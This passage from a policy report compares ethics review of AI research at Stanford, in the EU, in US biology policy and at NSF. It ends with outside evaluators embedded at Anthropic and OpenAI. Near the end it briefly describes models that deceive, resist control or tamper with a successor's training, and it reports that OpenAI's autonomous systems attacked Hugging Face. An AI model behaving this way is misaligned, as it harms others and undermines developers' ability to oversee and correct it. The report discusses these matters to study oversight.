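Stanford does not appear to have evaluated the review's outcomes since its first year, and its page on the ESR still presents the 2021 results as the evaluation. In 2024, Stanford HAI wrote that the process influences researchers' future work as well as their current projects, but gave no supporting data. The ESR's founders seem to want better evidence. Bernstein and Levi took part in a discussion in which participants called for universities and companies to try different kinds of ethics review and evaluate them rigorously. CASBS, the Stanford research center that administers the ESR, summarizes the discussion in *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers*.

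The most useful addition would be a comparison group. HAI could ask all applicants for a statement, as it does now, but choose at random which teams receive the panel's comments before they start work. Withholding comments from the most dangerous projects would be irresponsible, so the experiment would have to cover only those of low or moderate concern. This would test the panel but not the statement, since every team would still write one. To test both together, another grant program that planned to adopt the ESR could introduce it for a random half of its applicants in the first year.

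Evaluators would then need to follow the projects for long enough to measure four things:

- **Changes to the plan.** Outsiders who did not know which teams had received comments would compare each proposal with the research that the team carried out. They could use the ICLR study's distinction between changes in wording and changes in method.
- **Commitments kept.** They would check each promise against the team's papers, code and data. *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations*, which concerns advisory committees for field experiments, recommends that researchers list and explain in print any decision that went against their committee's advice. A similar rule at Stanford would make this check much easier.
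- **Reduction in risk.** If a team promised to make a diagnostic model fairer, they would measure whether the gap in accuracy between groups had narrowed.
- **Later use.** They would find out who had adopted the results, and whether anyone had come to harm.

The last two would require a review after the research as well as before it. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues for this in research generally, partly because some researchers treat advance approval as a formality. Retrospective review is also useful in AI because a model's errors are much easier to measure once the model exists.

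Such an experiment would take years at a single university. Suppose that 20 percent of teams make a real change to their methods without the panel's comments, and 50 percent do so with them. By the usual statistical standards, evaluators would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. The ESR reviews roughly 35 proposals a year, so this would take more than two years even if every proposal were eligible. If the comments raised the share only from 20 to 35 percent, the experiment would need about 140 teams in each group and take eight years. Several universities working together could finish much sooner.

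Evaluators should also test whether the panel is consistent by giving the same proposals to two sets of panelists. Bernstein and colleagues expect the two sets to report similar levels of concern, but do not know whether they would identify the same risks. If the two sets identified different risks, a team's commitments would depend partly on who happened to read its proposal.

The study would still be unable to show whether the review prevents serious but rare harms. If one AI project in a thousand led to a disaster, there would be about an 85 percent chance of seeing none among 160 projects, even if the review did nothing. For these risks, evaluators would have to test the safeguards directly, for example by asking independent specialists to try to misuse a model that a team had promised to protect.

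## What happens when public funders impose such conditions?

Public funders handle many more proposals than Stanford does, so their schemes are a better test of whether grant conditions can work on a large scale. The European Commission reviews the ethics of the research it funds, including the possible effects of AI systems on society. The US government introduced strict new conditions on dangerous biological research in July 2026. Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2022 to consider risks to society when it awards grants, but the agency appears not to have changed its instructions to applicants.

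| | EU ethics appraisal | US policy on high-risk biology | NSF under the 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A shortlisted proposal for an EU research grant | A proposal for federal money for life sciences research | A proposal to which ethical and societal considerations apply |
| Harms covered | Harm to participants, society and the environment, including harm from later uses | Serious harm to society from altered biological agents; risks from certain foreign research | Risks to society that are readily foreseeable or quantifiable |
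| Who decides | The Commission, advised by independent ethics experts | The funding agency, advised by one federal review body | The NSF director |
| What the funder can withhold | The grant | The grant, existing funding and eligibility for up to five years | The grant, if the director considers it necessary |
| Known results | Little published evidence of its effects | Too new to judge | None, since NSF seems not to have started |

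### The European Union's ethics appraisal

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research program for 2021 to 2027. Applicants fill in a table of yes-or-no ethics questions on subjects ranging from human embryos to animal experiments. AI became a separate category in this program, as Karatzas (2022) noted in a presentation for the Commission. Applicants who answer yes to any question must also write a self-assessment. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), the self-assessment has two sections of up to 5,000 characters (about 800 words) each, and applicants can add an annex.

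A project does not need human participants to raise an ethics issue. The researchers on the toxicity project, who use only data about chemicals, would have to declare that they were developing an AI system. They would then have to explain how they would avoid bias, protect fundamental rights and reduce any other ethical risks. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) lists further questions for AI projects:

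- Could the system stigmatize or discriminate against people, for example because of their race, disability or sexual orientation?
- Does it interact with, replace or influence human decisions, such as those that affect health or human rights?
- Could it harm society or the environment, "either through intended applications or plausible alternative uses"?
- Does it raise other ethical issues, such as deception or addiction?

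The question about harm to society is almost the reverse of the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects. Applicants must consider effects on democracy and jobs and the risk of mass surveillance, and plan to reduce the risks during the research, while the system is in use, and afterward. In serious or complex cases, the Commission may also require an assessment of the system's effects on human rights. A European team proposing the Stanford study of faces and sexual orientation would have had to address discrimination before receiving any money.

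The same guide covers other EU funding programs, but the Commission puts the question about harm to society only to Horizon Europe applicants. Applicants to the European Defence Fund instead answer questions about discrimination, human control and autonomous weapons.

Broad rules can also obstruct research that might protect people. The Commission's guide describes systems that risk deceiving or manipulating people as potentially "inherently problematic". The persuasion project, in which a chatbot tries to change participants' opinions, might meet that description even if its purpose was to learn how to resist manipulation. The researchers could tell participants in advance that they would be talking to a chatbot, but the experts would still have to decide whether the chatbot's persuasion was manipulative.

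#### Misuse

Applicants must separately consider whether anyone could use their materials, methods or findings unethically. The Commission's examples include surveillance technology and profiling tools that others could use to harass a minority. If this is a concern, applicants must assess the risk and explain how they will prevent misuse. They might use dummy data, appoint an independent ethics adviser or publish only part of their results.

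The last of these measures limits what a malicious user can obtain, so it is stronger than the Stanford toxicity researchers' initial promise to publicize a tool's proper uses. But it also withholds useful results from other scientists, and it may achieve little if the missing part is easy to reproduce.

Applicants report some kinds of misuse on a different form, the security issues table. It covers research that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or commit crimes or terrorism, so the weapons risk in the toxicity project would belong there. The Commission tells applicants to put any other potential misuse in the ethics table. Stanford has no similar catch-all rule for harm during a study to people who are not its subjects, such as the teacher in a tutoring trial.

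#### From the proposal to the grant agreement

The European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022) describes the next stage, ethics screening, in which two ethics experts examine each shortlisted proposal in full, along with the self-assessment. The exceptions are proposals without ethics issues, which can be cleared at an earlier pre-screening, and those that involve human embryos or embryonic stem cells, which go directly to a more detailed ethics assessment.

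Karatzas explains that the scientific evaluators assess an AI system's technical robustness as part of the proposal's scientific quality, and the ethics experts take this assessment into account, so they need not judge reliability themselves. This division seems sensible because a philosopher or lawyer may be unable to tell whether a diagnostic model will fail in a new hospital. The division helps less with misuse, since a robust surveillance system may be more dangerous than an unreliable one.

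Screening can end in clearance, clearance with conditions, or referral to an ethics assessment. Serious or complex issues lead to an assessment, and the Ljubljana guide's examples include potential misuse and AI applications in which people and machines work together. Applicants then supply more information or documents. The Commission cannot finance a proposal that still lacks clearance after a second assessment. At Stanford, by contrast, HAI's leadership may still fund a project that has not satisfied the ESR panel.

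The Commission can also write an ethics requirement into the grant agreement as a "deliverable" that the researchers must submit. For example, if the experts wanted the team on the face project to test its model separately on people with dark skin, the agreement could require a report of the results. The team would break its contract if it did not provide one. During the project, the Commission may carry out ethics checks, reviews or audits with the help of independent experts. Researchers must keep their approvals and other documents for inspection and report substantial new ethics issues.

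This holds researchers to a mitigation commitment better than Stanford's final report does, since seed grant winners need not mention the commitment in that report. But a later check is not guaranteed for most projects. A deliverable can also be a document, so a team could submit an excellent plan for reducing bias without reducing it.

The timing of the European requirement is also useful, because applicants have to consider ethics while they are still writing the plan. Canada's federal funding agreements require ethics approval before funds are released but not when researchers submit their proposals, according to *Ethics and integrity*, a comparison by ISED, the Canadian industry department.

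#### What is known of the results

Neither the Commission's guidance nor the Ljubljana guide gives the number of proposals that experts have reviewed, cleared with conditions or refused. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the threat of refusal is real or whether most AI projects pass unchanged. Stanford's scheme is much smaller, but its organizers have published more about what happened to its proposals.

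Applicants may concentrate on familiar matters. The Ljubljana guide advises researchers to write about informed consent, data protection and ethics approvals, and its example of a negative impact is hazardous chemical waste. Similarly, nanoscience applicants in the British experiment discussed laboratory safety and left out future effects on society. However, the guide is one university's advice and does not show what applicants write or how the Commission's experts respond.

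The Commission's instructions are also dated. In April 2026, Ljubljana still directed researchers to the 2021 version, which describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal. The questions are general enough to apply to newer systems, but the examples of risk predate today's chatbots and AI agents.

### American controls on dangerous biology

The closest American precedent for a dual-use condition comes from biology. Some researchers alter viruses or bacteria to learn how they might become more dangerous. This work can help with vaccines and outbreak preparation, but an altered organism could start an epidemic if it escaped or someone released it deliberately. Since 2012 the federal government has issued several policies on such work, most recently the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

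President Trump ordered the new policy in May 2025. The policy, dated July 20, 2026 and released later that month, replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. A project falls under the ban only if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, which include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. Second, the project must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an overwhelmed health system or major losses in farming.

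Research that might meet this definition can receive federal money only after a review in several stages:

1. The lead researcher attests in writing whether the proposal is, or could be, dangerous gain-of-function research. The institution certifies the answer.
2. If it could be, the researcher and a committee at the institution make an initial assessment of risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences.
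3. If a federal agency is considering the proposal for funding, the researcher and committee complete a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
4. A single federal review body, independent of the individual agencies' own reviews, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.

An institution's committee for reviewing pathogen research must examine possible consequences for society, including the danger that published information could itself cause harm. Since the government expects this committee to judge such effects in advance, the long-range-effects clause that binds IRBs doesn't reflect a general federal view that such judgments are impossible.

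The conditions continue after the award. The institution's committee must check at least once a year that researchers are following their plan. If work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead researcher must stop the work immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that, for the purposes of the False Claims Act, compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. The act is a federal law against obtaining public money by deception, so a false attestation could lead to a lawsuit as well as the loss of a grant.

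#### Whether the policy covers AI models

The policy covers computational work mainly when it leads to work with real organisms. If researchers use a model to design a more transmissible virus and propose to make it, the usual prohibition and review apply. But the policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even to develop software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

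The new policy also drops the 2024 recommendation that institutions voluntarily review such models. Instead, the White House's science office will convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the administration's AI plan had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's biosecurity advisory board had by then discussed software that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

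There is a reasonable case for leaving computational work out. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and reviewers can intervene when somebody proposes to make the organism. Requiring approval for every biological model would also burden much harmless research. In a June 2026 open letter, technology executives and scientists called for controls at this later stage, asking Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

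This approach can fail when someone other than the model's builder makes the organism. A federally funded team could publish a model without planning to use it in a laboratory, and someone with no federal grant could then download it. By the time anyone proposed or attempted an experiment, the government would have lost its chance to put conditions on the model's release.

The policy also covers only biological agents and toxins of biological origin. In the best-known example of dual use in AI drug discovery, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' software generated a nerve agent. The agent is a synthetic chemical, so the policy would not apply even if a federally funded researcher proposed to make it, though other laws restrict chemical weapons.

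#### Early objections

Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too weak or too strict. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall fears that the policy will discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

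The suspensions that followed the 2025 order suggest how much research broad definitions can cover. Officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). They also stopped some work on antibodies. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden epidemic that people fear most. But a tuberculosis experiment could still be dangerous, for example if it made the bacterium resistant to drugs, so the fact that a project involved tuberculosis does not by itself show that suspending it was a mistake.

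NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency had its own rules. Federal agencies had 120 days, until November 2026, to issue such guidance, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees. The policy is in force, but nobody can yet say whether the full system catches dangerous projects or merely delays useful ones.

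The federal review body will have to publish an annual report on its recommendations. This could help address Lipsitch's criticism that the 2024 policy would not give the public detailed information about the research under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). But officials may leave out information that could compromise security or reveal business secrets, and the report may be too general for outsiders to judge the decisions.

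### The National Science Foundation

NSF funds research across science and engineering, including computing, so a condition on its grants could reach much more AI research than a biology policy could. The agency already judges proposals on intellectual merit, which is their potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which is their potential to benefit society. In practice, applicants explain the good their work might do, and have little reason to mention possible harms because they are competing for money.

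Congress tried to change this in section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 19052 (Research ethics)*). The section gave NSF 24 months to start requiring applicants to include ethical and societal considerations in their proposals, where applicable. NSF's director must evaluate these before making an award, taking account of relevant comments from peer reviewers.

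The requirement is weaker than it first appears. Under the law, applicants "may include, as appropriate" any readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society, along with ways to reduce them, or they may assert that no such risks are apparent. Many might sincerely do so, since more than half of the biomedical scientists whom McCormick and colleagues surveyed expected their research to raise no such questions. The considerations affect funding decisions only "as deemed necessary by the Director". Recipients would not have to report on their commitments either, since NSF only has to encourage them to update their account of risks and benefits each year.

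A stricter law, without the option to declare no apparent risk, might have led some applicants to invent risks. NSF funds a lot of basic research, and a mathematician may have nothing useful to say about the social effects of a theorem. The option's value depends on whether somebody checks the declaration, as the European experts can do when they read the whole proposal.

#### The 2024 consultation

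The 24 months ended on August 9, 2024. Later that month, NSF requested public comments on how to carry out the law. Its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* contained seven questions, including how to identify risks and how to add them to the agency's instructions and reviews. Comments were due on December 13. NSF said it would use them to inform future programs and funding opportunities, but it did not set a date for new instructions.

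In its reply, Stanford HAI proposed extending the broader-impacts statement to cover harms as well as benefits. NSF could turn its existing examples of benefits around, so that an applicant who might improve people's well-being would also consider how the work could damage it. Reviewers would then judge three things:

- the project's potential to harm society
- whether the plan includes a way to evaluate possible harm
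- how well qualified the team or its institution is to assess and reduce that harm.

Stanford HAI acknowledged that this would take more time and expertise. It suggested adding one or two reviewers to NSF's existing panels, which might be quicker than setting up a separate process.

The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), which represents biological researchers, gave NSF nearly the opposite advice. FASEB's *Washington Update* explains that NSF chooses panelists for their knowledge of a scientific field, and they may lack the expertise to assess risks to society. FASEB recommended a uniform process outside merit review, which is closer to the ESR's original design, with its separate panel, than Stanford's own proposal for NSF is.

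Stanford's proposal would be easier to apply to many grants, but it would lose much of what researchers valued in the ESR. An extra reviewer could criticize a plan without discussing it with the team or helping to improve it. The agency would also weigh the ethics score against scientific merit, so it might fund a brilliant but risky project unchanged. It could more easily require specific changes in a separate check after merit review, because it would already know which projects it wanted to fund.

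#### What NSF has done since

NSF has archived the 2024 request. As of April 2026, its *Proposal Preparation Instructions* had separate sections on human subjects, laboratory animals and dual-use biology, but none on risks to society. More than two years after the deadline, the agency seems not to have made the change Congress required.

Part of the delay comes from wider disputes over federal grants. In January, NSF postponed a new edition of its rules until the White House budget office had revised its general guidance on grants (*Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, 2026). NSF later published a draft for comment, which replaced the old dual-use terms with "Dangerous Gain of Function" and added a senior leadership review of funding recommendations, according to a 2026 edition of FASEB's *Washington Update*. Van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change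 Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew a plan in November to align its grantmaking with the budget office's proposal. It is unclear how much of the draft will survive.

The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, has meanwhile considered changes to merit review that could make a question about harm less likely. COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* describes a December 2025 report that recommended renaming broader impacts "Societal Benefits". The new name would fit how applicants already use the criterion, but it would make them even less likely to discuss harm under it. In slides from February, the National Science Board (2026) proposed that reviewers consider a wide range of viewpoints when applying both criteria, which might still leave room for some discussion of risk.

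NSF may also find it harder to recruit the additional reviewers that Stanford HAI suggested. In late 2025 the agency reduced the minimum number of external reviewers for a proposal to two, according to Monmouth University. Adding one specialist in social risks to a two-reviewer panel would increase the work of review by half.

### Scale, consistency and the choice of risks

The European scheme suggests that a large funder can review ethics without asking a full panel to discuss every project. Applicants do the first sorting by answering yes-or-no questions, two experts examine most of the shortlisted proposals, and only the serious or complex cases need a detailed assessment. Stanford's organizers have considered similar sorting. But sorting helps only if it rarely clears a dangerous project, and without published results, nobody outside the Commission can tell how often that happens.

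The American biology policy relies more heavily on researchers' own declarations. Funding agencies review the declarations for proposals they may fund, and the federal review body can audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the negative ones each year. Suppose that ten negative declarations in a year were wrong, the agencies missed them all, and the auditors recognized every error they examined. Auditing the full 25 percent would catch two or three of the ten on average. The auditors would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one error, but any particular dangerous project would have a 75 percent chance of escaping the audit. The threat of losing five years of funding may deter dishonest researchers, but it won't help those who fail to notice a risk.

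A central review body can treat similar projects alike, which separate university boards often fail to do. The American policy only partly achieves this, because each university first decides which proposals need review. Two universities with similar proposals could disagree about whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", the policy's standard for potentially dangerous research, and only one would send its proposal to the federal body.

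A list of dangerous organisms would be easier to apply consistently, because researchers could look up an organism and know at once whether they needed a review. But the list would miss an unlisted microbe that became dangerous after a small change. In 2026 the government moved from a list to a general assessment of risk for all biological agents, which led to the uncertainty that Lipsitch criticized. The government could reduce this uncertainty by publishing worked examples of projects that do and do not need review.

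For AI, a list of dangerous technologies would be even less reliable. Stanford HAI argues that reviewers should examine a technology in the setting where people will use it, because the same tool can raise different problems in a hospital and a school. The EU's questions about discrimination, human decisions and harm to society fit this approach better than a list of forbidden models. But these questions still depend on applicants and experts who can imagine how a system might cause harm outside the laboratory.

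## How much AI research does a grant condition miss?

A condition on university grants misses almost all of the leading AI models, because companies build them with their own money. It could reach a much larger share of published research, since most papers come from universities. But Stanford's condition applies only to one institute's grants, and researchers there have several ways to work without meeting it.

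### Models and papers

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 91.6 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies and universities together produced another five, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI released 19. The count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that picks models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation, so it would probably miss a small diagnostic model that does harm in a few hospitals.

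Publications show nearly the opposite pattern. Among AI papers from 2024 with known affiliations, universities produced 68.1 percent, government institutions 12.4 percent and companies 11.5 percent. In the United States, the company share was about a quarter. Company papers made up 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers from 2022, but only six of the top 100 from 2024.

These counts probably understate how much research companies do, because companies can choose not to publish their results. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 without the training code. If every university adopted a grant condition, it might cover much of the published literature and still have almost no influence over the most powerful systems.

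### The money

In the roughly four and a half years to November 2024, the ESR reviewed proposals worth just over $67 million. Quartz, citing the same index, put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, which works out to about $67 million every two hours.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, since investment also pays for data centers, sales staff and products. Totals for public and philanthropic grants are harder to find. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post on a grant-search company's website, gives some figures for research on AI ethics, fairness and governance, but not for AI research in general. Much of this money presumably goes to people who already study harm and least need a condition that makes them think about it.

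| Funding | Period or date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's first group of responsible-technology projects | Reported February 2026 | $18 million |
| One call for proposals from the foundation Open Philanthropy | Reported February 2026 | $40 million |
| All grants distributed by HAI | Since its founding | Over $60 million |
| Proposals reviewed by the ESR | 2020 to November 2024 | Over $67 million |
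| Ten foundations' funding for AI ethics and governance | Reported February 2026 | $500 million |
| Private investment in AI in the United States | 2025 | $285.9 billion |

The HAI figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Grant Programs*, which also counts 600 research projects. The ESR had reviewed about 160 proposals by November 2024 and, at its usual rate of 35 a year, would have reached about 230 two years later. So more than half of HAI's projects have probably never gone through it, some because they predate it. The ESR must have covered a much larger share of the funding, because it has reviewed some of the largest grants. The $67 million it has reviewed exceeds the roughly $60 million that HAI has distributed, perhaps because the larger figure includes later years of funding that only some teams receive.

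### Ways around the condition inside a university

A grant condition misses unfunded work. A professor on a salary or a student with a fellowship could carry out the face project without applying for a grant, because it needs only public photographs and a modest computer. A university could require a statement for every AI project, but it would have no payment to withhold and would depend on researchers to come forward, which is the self-selection that the ESR's designers wanted to avoid. Thesis committees could close part of the gap by asking for a statement before they approve a student's plan.

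A grant condition can miss research funded by gifts and corporate contracts. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* explains that HAI draws on donors, foundations, industry partners and government grants. A company's money is subject to review if HAI awards it through a competition with an ESR requirement, but not if the company pays a laboratory directly. The university's contracts office could extend the review to direct payments by refusing to open an account until the review is complete. Gifts are harder to review because a donor may support a laboratory's work in general, which leaves reviewers no plan to read. The university could release such a gift project by project, once each has been reviewed.

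A team that dislikes the review can apply to a different funder, and NSF still has no equivalent. Even programs connected with HAI may not all require the ESR. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, for a 2026 competition linked to the Hoover Institution, describes a review for "merit and alignment with the call" and does not mention the ESR in that passage. Stanford could extend the condition to all its internal funds, but it could not bind outside funders. No one knows how many researchers avoid the ESR this way, because Bernstein and colleagues surveyed only people who had gone through it.

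A team could also split its work, asking HAI to pay for the harmless part and another funder to pay for the rest. This would be harder to hide if applicants had to describe the whole project and its other funding.

**Changes after the award.** Suppose the researchers on the persuasion project win a grant to study conversations about recycling, then decide halfway through to study voting. A review done before the award would miss the change, but this gap is the easiest to close. A funder could require teams to report major changes before making them, as review boards already do, and could make each year's money depend on an updated statement. HAI could ask for that statement when Hoffman-Yee teams compete for their later years of funding. According to Stanford HAI, the teams also present their work to HAI's directors after six months, so HAI could ask about their mitigation commitments then.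 A one-year seed grant has no later years of funding, so HAI would have to hold back part of the award until the middle of the project.

**Reuse by others.** Grant conditions do not bind strangers who download published code or finished models. Uploads of models to Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A funder can influence only how the original team releases its work. It could require the team to keep a risky model on its own computers and let people send it questions, as the developers of 45 of the 95 notable models did in 2025. The team could then refuse suspicious users or withdraw the model, but other scientists could not examine it fully, and somebody would have to pay for the computers after the grant ended. A license that forbids harmful uses costs less, but it will do little to stop people who are willing to break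 it.

### Access to computing as a lever

A university that owns a large computing cluster could require ethics review before granting time on it. This would cover both unfunded and externally funded projects that need the cluster. Reviewers could also examine a project more than once, because a team that wants to train a bigger model usually has to request more time. A jump from a small test to a month of training could alert them that the project may have changed.

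Attaching ethics review to grants of computing time works badly when researchers can get the computing they need cheaply. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals generated its 40,000 toxic molecules within hours, and the study of sexual orientation and faces started from existing face recognition software. A team can also rent machines from a cloud company or accept free time from one. Some small models now compete with much larger ones. The AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A threshold based on computing time would catch large projects, which are not necessarily the harmful ones.

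A low threshold would catch more research but also a lot of routine work. A better rule might combine the amount of computing with a few questions about the data and the intended use, so that a small facial recognition project would need review and a large weather project might not. Cloud companies could in principle apply a similar rule to customers outside universities, but they would need a reason to turn away business.

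### When reviewers can recognize a harm

A grant panel reviews a project when it is still easy to change and its effects are mostly guesswork. This is the best time to catch design faults, such as a skin disease dataset with few dark-skinned people, or a tutoring system whose goal leads it to neglect students likely to drop out.

Dual-use research needs a second review at publication. A panel can see from a proposal that someone might misuse a toxicity model, but it can't tell how accurate the model is on dangerous substances until the model is finished, or how much the paper would help a poisoner until there is a draft. Reviewers could then decide whether to publish everything, leave out some details or restrict access. They can also check whether the wording of the results is likely to stigmatize a group. Some conferences can act at this point. Nishi and colleagues note that NeurIPS rejected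 one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally. According to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), the Partnership on AI recommended in May 2021 that researchers consider the consequences of their work early and disclose possible harms when they publish.

Other harms become clear only in use. Stanford HAI describes a hypothetical tool for advising doctors, whose developers promise to design it to assist them, not replace them. The panel might find this promise insufficient because doctors may still rely on the tool too much, especially with patients who have complicated illnesses and need more attention. It could ask for a better design, but how far doctors trust a tool also depends on their workload, their training and what the hospital expects of them, so someone has to watch them use it. Stanford HAI also describes a real project to help teachers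 adapt lessons with a language model, whose team worried that teachers with little technical experience would be at a disadvantage. A school could observe whether they were within a few weeks. Job losses and insurers' decisions about coverage also depend on the buyer, so employment law and insurance regulation are likely to do more about them than a grant panel can.

Loss of control does not fit this sequence, because it can happen before anyone publishes or sells a model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. A model that acts against its developers' wishes might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before release would come too late, and a review of the original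 research plan would probably come too early to reveal how the model behaves. Reviewers would have to examine the model repeatedly during development, which at the leading companies means working inside them.

### What reviews research inside companies

Companies rely first on their own staff for ethics review. Besides Microsoft Research's program, *Human participants in AI research* (2023) mentions an Institutional Review Committee that Google DeepMind established in 2019. The paper recommends that independent reviewers include scientific experts, people who know research ethics, and community representatives. A company that voluntarily sets up a committee can choose whether to follow this advice.

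Two leading companies went further in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outsiders would work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise after it became known that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face.

#### Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company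 can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders can examine this evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

METR's reports of November 5 show how much such an arrangement can reveal. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the removals, so readers know that they must take a good deal on trust.

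The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An internal reviewer could have raised the same doubt, but the public might never have heard about it.

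#### OpenAI

OpenAI's program, announced on November 16, has four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend) and the company's safeguards and monitoring. Two of the assessors have published their terms in some detail.

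Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, beginning in early December, on how well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove nonpublic information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. However, an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work.

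Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models in training, testing and internal use try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work was essential to the agreement.

Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised, and Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage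 employees who know of a problem from speaking up. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) shares the complaint about the broken promise but credits the company for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to choose any.

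#### Who can stop a project

None of these terms lets an assessor stop a project. HAI can withhold funding from a research team, but METR can withhold only its approval from Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before METR's team moved in, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies' employees, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed the social ties itself. Its doubts about the warning threshold suggest that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but Gyges's point about authority still holds.

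This kind of evaluation is also hard to fund. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, about three times the value of everything the ESR had reviewed by November 2024. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. An evaluator that depends on money from the company it evaluates may be reluctant to criticize it, while one that refuses the money, as Transluce does, may be unable to afford a large team.

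The outside assessors also have a different focus from the ESR, whose most common concern is bias. Transluce and Apollo will concentrate on whether models deceive people or resist control. A company's diagnostic model that worked poorly for patients with dark skin would fall outside both assessors' assignments. Extending the ESR's questions to companies would therefore cover harms like this one even where outside assessors are already at work.

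### Whether partial coverage still helps

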